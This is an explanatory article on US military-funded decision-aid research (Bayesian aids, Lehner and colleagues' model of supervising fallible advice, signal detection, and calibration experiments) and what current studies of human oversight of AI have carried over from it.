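# What Military Decision-Aid Research Found About People Supervising Automated Advice, and What AI Oversight Kept of It

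## Who paid for the research and what its terms mean

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the US armed services and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, paid psychologists and engineers to study how people use advice from computers. Much of the work concerned decision aids, which are programs that give a person an assessment or a recommended action to accept or reject. The researchers also studied how people weigh evidence, learn from feedback and supervise machines that mostly run themselves, and how well they know the limits of their own knowledge. People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems today do a similar job when they check a model's answers or approve a software agent's actions. "Military research" is only a rough label for the field, since NASA and civilian bodies paid for some of its best-known results.

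### More data than a commander could combine

In *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978) argued that people base a decision on a few items of information, so a system that merely supplies more will mostly supply data that nobody uses. They were disputing a common belief behind the elaborate displays and communications of 1970s command posts, that commanders decided badly because they lacked information. The Army expected the same trouble from its plans to automate the tactical operations center. Johnson, Halpin and Andrews (1981), in *Bibliography*, a list of Army research on command and control, summarized a 1977 project to find aids because automated systems would bring a "proliferation of data to be organized and analyzed".

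The case against unaided judgment rested on some fifteen years of experiments that compared people with Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising an opinion when new evidence comes in. In its odds form the rule is short:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds on one hypothesis over another before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be under the first hypothesis than under the second. In a 1966 experiment, Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards used two bags of poker chips, one with 60 red and 40 blue, the other with 40 red and 60 blue. They picked a bag at random and drew chips from it one at a time, putting each back. Every red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 60/40, or 1.5, and every blue chip divides them by 1.5. Eight reds and four blues give odds of 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1, or a probability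 of roughly 84 percent. People typically adjusted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers called this conservatism and found it in many similar tasks.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) reviewed experiments in which the evidence came in stages, as when a physician infers the state of a patient's lungs from the sound of a thumped chest and then infers a disease from the state of the lungs. People made a best guess at the first stage and then treated it as certain, and their conclusions were too extreme. Much military intelligence comes in stages like this, so a commander might err in either direction depending on how the evidence arrived.

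*Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) proposed dividing the labor as a remedy. People estimate the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and a computer combines the estimates using Bayes' theorem. This assumes that people judge individual pieces of evidence well and go wrong only in combining them. That assumption was open to doubt from the start. Fischer and colleagues themselves described an experiment in which people watched where bombs fell and judged which of two targets was under attack. The experimenters had told participants how hits scatter around a target, but the participants apparently considered only the ratio of the distances to the two targets. An aid that combines people's likelihood ratios will multiply errors of this kind.

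Fischer and colleagues also admitted that no one could say "if, or by how much, actual decisions were improved" when the aids were used in service. A busy command would not accept experimental controls, important decisions were mostly one of a kind, and a good decision could still turn out badly. The aids therefore had to be judged by laboratory results, reasoning from axioms, and whether users liked them.

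### Four sponsors and a small circle of contractors

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) handout *Psychological Sciences Division FY 1976 Programs* (1976), prepared for the division's annual reviews, shows where the division's money went that year, contract by contract. ONR's Engineering Psychology Programs group, under Martin Tolcott, funded basic research on displays, controls and human judgment, such as how bright a sonar display should be, how an operator steers an undersea manipulator, and how an intelligence analyst forms a picture of a target from incomplete reports.

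The same group ran Operational Decision Aids, a development project that began in 1974 and aimed to test computer aids for a naval task force commander and staff. A task force commander took advice from about twenty staff officers. The 1976 handout lists ten contracts under the project. Only some were for aids, because the Navy was also paying for the means of testing them. Stanford Research Institute analyzed the commander's decisions and wrote warfare scenarios, the University of Pennsylvania built a computer test bed, the firm Analytics developed performance measures, and another firm, CACI, studied how the staff might have to reorganize once the aids arrived.

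DARPA, which appears under its older name, ARPA, in many of the reports, had a broader aim. Its Advanced Decision Technology Program was to develop decision-making methods and pass them to users across the Department of Defense. ONR monitored the work for DARPA. By 1976 DARPA had put several research groups it had supported separately since 1973 under one main contractor, Decisions and Designs, Incorporated, of McLean, Virginia. The company ran case studies on real defense problems. Ronald Howard at Stanford analyzed decision models, while Ward Edwards at the University of Southern California and Paul Slovic's group at the Oregon Research Institute did experiments on judgment and its biases. Harvard and the firm Perceptronics were also in the program by 1978.

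The Army Research Institute paid for work closer to the field: aids for choosing tactics, studies of how to enter and display data, and training for people who interpret images and sensor readings. It also owned a simulated command post, SIMTOS, in which an officer played the division's intelligence or operations chief against a computer. Cook and Herzs (1979), in *Development of Scenario Material to Support Two-Person Play Within SIMTOS*, planned a version for two players. They considered giving the intelligence officer some false reports and correcting them later, but decided against it because they expected this to produce little beyond more frequent reactions to a changed situation. Their decision was a loss for the study of oversight, because an experimenter cannot see whether an officer would catch a false report if every report is true.

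Air Force laboratories had started earliest. In one of their studies, *An Application of Bayes Theorem as a Hypothesis-Selection Aid* (Southard, Schum and Briggs, 1964), an eight-man team used simulated reconnaissance to assess threats from a made-up aggressor. Schum, Goldstein and Southard continued this line of work at Ohio State University with a simulated threat-diagnosis system, described in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation*. Edwards (1966) reported to the Air Force's Decision Sciences Laboratory in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*. The Air Force also paid for the 1973 manuscript that Fischer, Edwards and Kelly turned into their review.

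The same researchers and contractors worked for several military sponsors. Edwards worked for the Air Force and then for DARPA. Decisions and Designs led the DARPA program and built aids for the Navy and the Army. *A Prototype Aid for Evaluating Alternative Courses of Action for Tactical Engagement* (Kibler, Watson and colleagues, 1978) describes the Army aid. The company was still advising the Army when *Issues in the Design and Evaluation of Decision-Analytic Aids* (Adelman, Donnell and colleagues, 1984) discussed how to judge such products. So when reports for different services agree that aids are promising, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reports were independent. Fischer and colleagues' review also came from Decisions and Designs, which makes their admission about the missing field evidence more credible.

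### Four lines of work

Decision analysis breaks a choice into the probability of each possible situation and the value of each action in each situation, then recombines them by formula. In *Decision Analysis as an Element in an Operational Decision Aiding System* (1976), Peterson, Randall and colleagues tried out the Navy's Execution Aid, which used this method, on naval personnel. Before an operation, users entered a few hypotheses about what the enemy might be doing, how strongly each warning sign would support each hypothesis, and how good each response would be if that hypothesis were true. The program calculated the probabilities at which one response became better than another. During the operation, it updated the probabilities as signs came in and recommended a response when they crossed a threshold. The first case was an attack by anti-ship missiles. Peterson and colleagues found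 that the thresholds shifted a good deal with the commander's attitude to risk, which the program assumed was neutral.

Researchers studying judgment and feedback examined how people combine several imperfect clues and whether they improve with practice. One method was to fit a statistical equation to a person's past judgments, which shows how much weight the person gives each clue. Improvement was hard to achieve. Slovic and colleagues cited an experiment in which people became accurate at a probability task after the experimenters told them the correct answers, but lost the skill when the task changed. Outside the laboratory, people get no feedback on many decisions, and they can distort the feedback they do get, for instance by remembering a prediction as firmer than it was.

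A third group of researchers studied confidence. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues described, people answered general-knowledge questions and gave the odds that each answer was right. They were often certain of wrong answers, and they believed their odds enough to join a gambling game in which their overconfidence led to severe losses. An officer in a command post who cannot tell a sound judgment from a shaky one will not know when to defer to a machine.

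Supervisory control research studied people who direct a partly automatic system and step in when needed. The Office of Naval Research had researchers at the University of Illinois look for ways to automate flying tasks while leaving the pilot the minimum essential authority. With DARPA money, Perceptronics built a program that inferred a person's preferences from their decisions and could then offer predictions, recommend a response or take over. The task was simulated intelligence gathering with sensors that differed in cost and reliability. The broader effort to rank such ways of dividing work between people and machines led to a ten-level scale of automation.

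### How much of Tversky and Kahneman's work the military paid for

The most famous defense-funded research is by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973), they argued that people judge probabilities by a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. People judge likelihood by how closely something resembles a type (representativeness) or how easily examples come to mind (availability), and they estimate quantities by adjusting a starting figure, usually too little (anchoring). In one experiment, people read personality sketches and judged whether each described an engineer or a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times as high in the first group ((0.7/0.3)²), but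 the two groups gave essentially the same answers.

According to the cover page of the August 1973 report, ARPA sponsored the work through ONR under a contract with the Oregon Research Institute. The contract ran from May 1 to December 31, 1973 and was worth $87,201, with Slovic as principal investigator and Tolcott as scientific officer. That sum covered the institute's whole contract, so it does not show how much went to Tversky and Kahneman. They had prepared the paper for a conference in Rome that September, and when they published it in an edited volume (Tversky and Kahneman, 1975), they thanked ARPA, ONR and the Hebrew University's research authority. Navy support continued for years. *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), a report on why people rate a conjunction of two events as likelier than one of the events alone, came from an ONR contract with Stanford.

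Tversky and Kahneman had published "Belief in the Law of Small Numbers" in 1971 and their first paper on representativeness in 1972, before the Oregon contract began, so this evidence suggests the military did not start the research program. The contract did support the synthesis that made the ideas famous, and it put the two men among the people designing decision aids.

### The terms, with an officer and an aid

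Suppose an officer on a warship has an aid that labels each approaching aircraft hostile or not hostile, and the officer can accept or reverse each label. The aid is right about 90 of 100 aircraft. That 90 is the aid-alone baseline, the score the officer would get by always accepting the aid's advice.

Now suppose the officer accepts 81 of the 90 right labels and rejects the other nine. Those nine are cases of underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring advice when it is right. The officer also rejects four of the ten wrong labels and accepts six. Those six are cases of overreliance, which means accepting advice when it is wrong. (Some researchers call underreliance "disuse" and overreliance "misuse".) The officer accepts right advice 90 percent of the time and wrong advice 60 percent of the time, so the officer can tell them apart somewhat, which is called discriminating use. Yet the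 final score is 81 + 4 = 85, five below the 90 the aid would have scored alone. If all mistakes are equally serious, an officer improves on the aid only by rejecting more wrong labels than right ones.

Unless the aid is also scored alone, nobody would notice if a person's involvement made its results worse. An officer who scored 75 unaided and 85 with the aid would seem to prove the value of the partnership. At least one Navy contractor saw early on that the aid also had to be tested alone. *An Investigation of Selected Alternative Decision Aids* (Walsh and Schechterman, 1979) describes an experiment in which 16 people planned air strike routes past enemy sensors. The experimenters scored 24 problems three ways: the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the person guiding the algorithm. People guiding the algorithm did better than one of the two algorithms running by itself.

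Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If the officer says "80 percent sure" about 50 aircraft and is right about 40 of them, the officer is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 of the judgments are right, the officer is overconfident.

Outcome feedback gives a person only the right answer. After an exercise, for example, an instructor might tell an officer that the twelfth aircraft was an airliner. Cognitive feedback explains how the evidence relates to the outcome, how the person weighs that evidence, and how the two compare. The instructor might explain that a steady descent is a strong sign of attack and radio silence a weak one, show from the officer's record that he or she has been treating silence as the stronger sign, and compare the two patterns.

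### Carried over, rediscovered or forgotten

A finding from this research is carried over if AI oversight work uses it and credits the earlier research, rediscovered if later researchers found it again without that credit, and forgotten if current practice ignores it. For example, one rule from the research is that a person and an aid together should be compared with the aid alone. A team that reports this comparison for a human reviewer and an AI model has carried the rule over if it cites the older studies, and rediscovered it if it worked out the need for the comparison on its own and cites none of them. If companies have a person review a model's output but never measure whether the two together do better than the model alone, the rule is forgotten in practice, even if it still appears in journals.

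## Models of a person who may accept or reject fallible advice

A person who checks a good aid's advice can easily score worse than the aid alone. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) used a few lines of probability in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* to show that this should be expected unless the person can tell good advice from bad. All three worked for Decision Science Consortium, a Virginia company that had also done experiments for the Army. They named no sponsor, but they thanked Len Adelman and Dave Schum for comments, and both of those men had worked on military decision aids.

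### A better aid and a worse result

The example in the paper has an aid that is right 70 percent of the time and a user who, unaided, is right 60 percent of the time. The user knows that the aid makes mistakes, so he or she considers each recommendation before accepting or rejecting it. Suppose the user accepts half of them, and that the choice has nothing to do with whether the advice is right. The accepted half is then right 70 percent of the time. On the other half the user has to solve the problem in whatever time is left, and is right only 40 percent of the time. The pair's score is

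0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

That is 15 points below the aid and 5 points below the user working without it. With these numbers, the score rises linearly with the share of advice accepted, from 40 percent for a user who considers all the advice but rejects it, to 70 percent for one who accepts it all. The user has to accept more than two-thirds of the advice to do better than with no aid.

Lehner and colleagues doubted that a sensible user would simply defer to an aid with a better record, because few people who are responsible for a decision will hand it over to a program they know to be fallible. A later experiment by Starke and Baber, *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, supports them. Thirty-six people looked for financial fraud with an aid. Some were told that the aid was 100 percent reliable, others that it was 90 or 80 percent reliable, and the rest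 were told nothing about its reliability. Only the people who believed the aid was perfect followed it systematically.

Users might also learn about the problem by studying the advice, even if they reject it. Lehner and colleagues replied that a program can display its partial analysis without recommending anything, so this benefit is not a reason to give advice.

The models also did not assume that users accept right advice more often than wrong advice. To do so before working on the problem themselves, users would have to outperform an aid that is better at solving it. This argument is weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find. An officer who could not have planned a route might still notice that it crosses a minefield.

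### How much discrimination is enough

The paper then considers cases of discriminating use and a case in which the user knows when to work without the aid. All scores in the table are percentages.

| How the user treats the advice | Aid alone | User alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half, at random | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| Accepts 70 percent of right advice and 30 percent of wrong advice | 70 | 60 | 66 |
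| Accepts 90 percent of right advice and 10 percent of wrong advice | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Predicts own success correctly 70 percent of the time, and uses the aid when expecting to fail | 70 | 60 | 74.2 |

Only the last two pairs beat the better partner working alone. Lehner and colleagues called the 66 percent result a moderate improvement that more than made up for the burden of considering the advice. It beats the unaided user but is four points below the aid, so an organization that cared only about accuracy would remove the user. In the 68 percent case, the user is very discriminating and the aid is poor. In the 74.2 percent case, before seeing any advice, the user decides whether to consult the aid. Lehner and colleagues assumed for simplicity that this decision takes no time.

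A general condition follows from their equation. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *h* the share of right advice that a supervisor accepts, *f* the share of wrong advice that the supervisor accepts, and *r* the supervisor's accuracy after rejecting advice. The pair succeeds when the supervisor accepts right advice, or rejects advice and then finds the right answer:

score = *ah* + *r*[*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)]

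Accepting everything scores *a*. Setting the pair's score above *a* and rearranging gives

*r*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) > *a*(1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)

The left side is the share of problems the supervisor rescues, by rejecting wrong advice and finding the right answer, and the right side is the share the supervisor spoils, by rejecting right advice and then getting the problem wrong. In the 66 percent case, the supervisor rescues 8.4 problems in 100 and spoils 12.6. Equivalently, the share of rejected advice that is wrong must exceed 1 − *r*. For a supervisor who is right 40 percent of the time after rejecting advice, at least 60 percent of the rejected advice must be wrong for the supervisor to rescue as many problems as they spoil.

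When there are only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other. The condition then reduces to the rule that the officer labeling aircraft must reject more wrong labels than right ones.

Better aids leave much less room for supervision to help. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time and the supervisor has *r* = 0.4, 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and rejecting all 50 rescues 20 problems. Each right recommendation rejected loses 0.6 of a problem on average, so the supervisor can reject at most 33 of the 950 right ones, or 3.5 percent, before the pair scores lower than the aid alone. If the supervisor catches only half of the errors, the limit is 16. The very discriminating user in the table, who accepts 90 percent of right advice and 10 percent of wrong advice, would score about 91 percent with this aid, compared with 95 percent for the aid alone.

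Lehner and colleagues suggested several ways to help users tell good advice from bad. In an earlier experiment by Lehner and Zirk, even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked greatly improved performance. An aid could also flag cases where much of its data is missing or where a small change in the inputs would change its recommendation. Training could warn people about the biases that make them overconfident. Few aids of the time gave such help, and the researchers observed that developers who want a customer to adopt a product are unlikely to advertise its weaknesses.

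### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

The first three scores in the table, and the condition, assume that a user who rejects advice is equally likely to be right whether the advice was right or wrong. Lehner and colleagues admitted that this is doubtful, since a person and an aid often draw on the same knowledge, especially when engineers build an expert system to imitate an expert. They tried an extreme case in which the aid solves every problem the user could have solved. They reported that the score of the user who accepts 70 percent of right advice and 30 percent of wrong advice would fall only from 68 to 67 percent, and they left shared errors out of the rest of the analysis.

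Lehner and colleagues made a slip in that comparison. The starting score was 66, and they also raised the user's accuracy after rejection from 40 to 60 percent. If it stays at 40, the score falls from 66 to 61. The drop understates the harm to supervision, because such a user is never right when the aid is wrong. Rejecting advice therefore never corrects an error, and the pair can't outperform the aid alone, however well the user spots errors. Lehner and colleagues concluded that the popular idea of modeling aids on human experts might be misguided.

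An experiment for the Army Research Institute tested the opposite situation, in which the person knows something the machine does not. In *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985) had novices identify simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile from five imperfect cues. The computer used four of the cues, and the operator had to work out the fifth through experience. In one condition, the computer made every decision and the operator could reverse any of them. In another, called screening, the computer directed the operator to the aircraft whose cues conflicted most. They also tested fully manual and fully automatic identification.

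With few aircraft, every arrangement that included a person beat the automatic system, but with many, only screening kept the full benefit of including one. The study was small and preliminary, but its result fits the condition well, because screening gives the supervisor cases in which the computer is weak. If the computer is right on only 55 percent of those cases and *r* is still 0.4, a supervisor who catches every error can reject more than half of the correct recommendations and still improve the result.

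*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes this overlap measurable by defining it as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person's gain from AI advice is the value of the new information minus a penalty for using the advice badly. In the paper's model, the penalty comes from correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's opinion as independent confirmation when both opinions rest partly on the same evidence, in effect counting that evidence twice.

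With low overlap, even people who make this mistake benefit from the advice. With medium overlap, the advice helps only if the AI is strong enough, and a weak AI makes people perform worse. With high overlap, AI advice is never the best arrangement. As the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. At every level of overlap, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice as it improves, unless people learn to use it better. The paper's review of earlier work cites nothing from before 2010, so its authors apparently rediscovered the problem of shared knowledge that Lehner and colleagues had noticed in 1989.

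The gain from separate evidence can be very large. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5 percent chance of having it. If both assess the patient and flag the disease, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83 percent. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors.

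### Where to set an alarm

Lehner's model takes the acceptance rates *h* and *f* as given. Signal detection theory explains such rates by two separate factors, the observer's ability to tell two situations apart and the observer's readiness to say "yes". In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) pointed out that the theory can describe a person, a machine or the two together, so all three can be measured in the same way.

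In the standard version, the observer gets a noisy reading that tends to be higher when a signal is present. The observer says "yes" whenever the reading passes a threshold, known as the criterion. Lowering the criterion produces more hits (correct detections) and also more false alarms. The observer's sensitivity, written *d′*, stays the same:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. If right advice counts as the signal and acceptance as "yes", *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The officer who accepted 90 percent of right labels and 60 percent of wrong ones has a *d′* of about 1.0, as does Lehner's user who accepts 70 percent of right advice and 30 percent of wrong advice. They are about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but the officer is more willing to accept advice.

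The very discriminating user, with rates of 90 and 10 percent, has a *d′* of about 2.6. This user lowered the 95 percent aid's score to 91 percent, mostly because the user's criterion was wrong. With the best possible criterion, the same user would reject about half of the wrong recommendations and only 1 in 200 of the right ones, and the pair would score about 95.7 percent. Even an excellent supervisor therefore adds less than one point to such an aid, and only by intervening rarely.

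An automatic alarm also has a criterion, which engineers can set. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed settings such as airliner cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor raises an alarm and a person checks it. They modeled the person and the monitor as two noisy channels whose errors partly coincide. Designers usually chose the criterion that gave the best mix of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this criterion does not give the best performance for the person and the monitor together.

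An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 20 of 1,000 events are real faults and a missed fault is as bad as ten false alarms. The monitor has a *d′* of 2. At a strict setting it detects 10 of the faults and raises about 22 false alarms. At a lenient setting it detects 17 faults and raises about 155 false alarms. An operator who checks an alarm confirms 90 percent of real faults and dismisses 90 percent of false alarms, but never looks at an event without an alarm. The table gives the total harm from misses and false alarms, counting a false alarm as 1.

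| Alarm setting | Monitor alone | Operator checks every alarm | Operator has time for 60 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 122 | 112 | 112 |
| Lenient | 185 | about 65 | about 155 |

The strict setting is better when the monitor works alone, but the lenient setting is much better when an operator checks its alarms, because the operator can dismiss a false alarm but cannot catch a fault that the monitor never reported. That advantage disappears once there are more alarms than the operator has time to check. Sorkin and Woods found that joint performance depended heavily on how well the operator's monitoring strategy and the alarm setting fit together, and that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload. The same choice between strict and lenient settings arises whenever software flags some of an AI system's actions for a person to review.

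### Experiments with people and AI since 2020

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the evidence needed to test these predictions. It is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

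On average, the person and the aid together did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Comparing the combination only with the person alone would have made it look successful.

Adding a person lowered the score when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54), but the combination beat both partners when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46). In Lehner's examples, the pair likewise did worse than the aid when the aid scored 70 percent, and better than either partner alone when it scored 55 percent.

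Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Since a review is either fake or genuine, participants must have overruled the AI when it was right about four more times per 100 reviews than when it was wrong. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Their data are consistent with this but do not test it directly.

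The average effect of combining people with AI also differed significantly by kind of task. It was negative for decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and positive for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (*g* = 0.19). The positive average came from only 34 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lehner's model covers only decisions, since a person who edits a draft is neither accepting nor rejecting it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

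The results varied widely between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The AI systems dated from 2023 or earlier. As models improve, AI alone will outperform people alone on more tasks, and in the experiments, adding a person to tasks of that kind made the results worse.

The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when to accept the AI's advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants did about 30 problems in one session, with no practice and without being told the right answers. Only ten of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants were told the right answers. Among results with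 AI explanations, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when people also got this feedback (*g* = 0.30), and clearly did worse when they did not (*g* = −0.31).

One would expect this if people need to see an aid fail before they can tell where it fails. But the positive figure comes from 24 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. No study in the set compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

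### Why people spoil highly reliable advice

In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked more closely at very good aids. The standard for using their advice comes from Bayes' theorem. If an aid detects 95 percent of signals and raises false alarms on 5 percent of other cases, its "yes" multiplies the odds of a signal by 19, so a person should need much less evidence of their own to say "yes" too. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a 2022 paper, describes Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 model, in which people move their criterion in the direction of the aid's advice, but not far enough. The people who drew poker chips in the 1960s experiments showed similar conservatism.

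If people adjust too little toward an aid's advice, they should lose the most when the best response is a large adjustment. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 127 people who did a detection task with and without an aid. Aided performance was always below the best possible, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The main fault was underreliance. People did not rely on the aid more when it improved or when they needed it more. In one earlier trial, intelligence analysts scored below their aid.

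In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in an online psychology magazine, gives three reasons why human involvement can make decisions worse. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate the system's accuracy, and they trust human judgment more than a machine's. *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) supports the second reason. In that experiment, people followed sensible decision rules but applied them to their own estimate of the aid's accuracy. Using the aid also usually slowed their decisions, a delay that Lehner and colleagues had included in their example. The In-Mind article keeps part of the older work, citing Sorkin and Woods when it recommends that systems show how confident they are. It does not cite Lehner and colleagues, although they had already made its main point.

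A supervisor may be there to reduce harm as well as to improve accuracy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It lists three increasingly difficult standards: the supervisor takes over when the system fails, the supervisor detects the system's errors, and the two together do better than either alone. The condition derived from Lehner's equation tests the third standard and treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that leaving a wrong recommendation in place does ten times as much harm as spoiling a right one. If the supervisor of the 95 percent aid caught every wrong recommendation, he or she could then reject up to 35 percent of the right ones and still reduce total harm.

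People may not catch rare, serious errors in automated advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether patients were heading for a medical emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the AI was most wrong, performance got worse by more than 100 percent, even when participants also had data that contradicted the prediction. A good average score can hide such failures, so if human reviewers are there to stop rare, serious errors, their overseers have to measure how often they do.

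## Experiments on whether people know how much they know

In Lehner and colleagues' table, a user who usually knew when to work without the aid got the best result. To know that, people need some idea of how good their own answers are. Starting in the 1970s, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research paid for experiments on this ability. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, ran many of them, first at the Oregon Research Institute and later at Decision Research, a branch of Perceptronics.

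### How to build and score a calibration curve

In a typical experiment, a person decides whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, then states the probability that the chosen answer is right, from 0.5 for a pure guess to 1.0 for certainty. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review for DARPA, explained how to turn many such replies into a curve. The researcher groups replies with similar probabilities, calculates the share of right answers in each group, and plots that share against the group's average stated probability. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

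In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) gave participants an example with two imaginary people, Paul and Baruch, who each answer 100 questions.

| Stated probability | Number of answers | Paul's right answers | Baruch's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
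| 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

Paul is perfectly calibrated. Baruch knows more than he thinks when he says 0.5, and he is wrong four times out of 20 when he says he is certain. The usual calibration score is the average squared gap between stated probability and share correct:

calibration score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*r* − *c*)²

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n* the number in a group, *r* the stated probability and *c* the share correct. Paul scores 0 and Baruch 0.018. A simpler measure of overconfidence is average stated probability minus overall share correct. Both men score zero on it, because each has an average confidence of 72 percent and 72 right answers. Baruch's overconfidence in some groups cancels his underconfidence in others.

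Calibration also differs from resolution, which is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Someone who said "72 percent" about every answer and got 72 of 100 right would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, and so would have no way to decide which problems to hand to an aid. The Brier score, a standard measure devised for weather forecasts, depends on both. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and Paul scores 0.167 to Baruch's 0.209.

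All these measures need many judgments. A perfectly calibrated person who says 0.7 about ten answers will often get five or nine of them right. If Paul answered another 100 questions with the same mix of probabilities, luck alone would give him an average calibration score of about 0.010, and with 200 questions about 0.005. In one experiment in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had only ten answers from each person in each condition, so they pooled the answers of all 68 people. Pooling makes the curve less noisy but hides differences between individuals. When many people answer the same few questions, one misleading question can also distort the whole curve. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave the example of a question asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

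### Typical results

Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the 1983 final report on a three-year Navy contract, describes a typical result in which people were 80 percent confident on average but got 65 percent of their answers right. People were right more often when they were more confident, but as their confidence rose from 50 to 100 percent, the share of right answers might rise only from 50 to 80 percent, so people who claimed to be certain were wrong about one time in five.

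Suppose an officer with that record uses an aid that is right 90 percent of the time. If each question has two possible answers and the officer and the aid make independent errors, the aid is right in about 69 percent of the cases where it contradicts an officer who feels certain.

People were underconfident on easy questions and became overconfident as questions got harder. Overconfidence was worse when they estimated quantities. Experimenters asked for ranges wide enough to miss the true value only 2 percent of the time, but people's ranges missed it 20 to 50 percent of the time. Knowing the subject did not by itself prevent overconfidence. The main exception was weather forecasters, who were well calibrated on events such as rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought this skill might come from their years of giving probabilities every day.

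Most of the questions concerned facts that someone already knew, but commanders mostly judge what will happen next. Fischhoff and MacGregor, whose work Perceptronics summarized, therefore asked people to predict elections, sports results and other events of the following month. Their confidence matched their accuracy to the same degree as on factual questions of equal difficulty.

### Training for calibration

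In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tried to teach people to judge how much they know. In the first of two experiments, people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and got comprehensive feedback on their own calibration after every session. The experimenters never revealed the right answers, so people could not improve by learning facts and had to change how they used the probabilities.

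They improved considerably, and almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. Koriat and colleagues reported that, for 12 of the participants, the average calibration score fell from 0.015 to 0.005 and overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated person would score about 0.005 on 200 answers because of chance variation, so there was little room left to improve on questions of this kind. The second experiment cut the training to three sessions and produced the same pattern.

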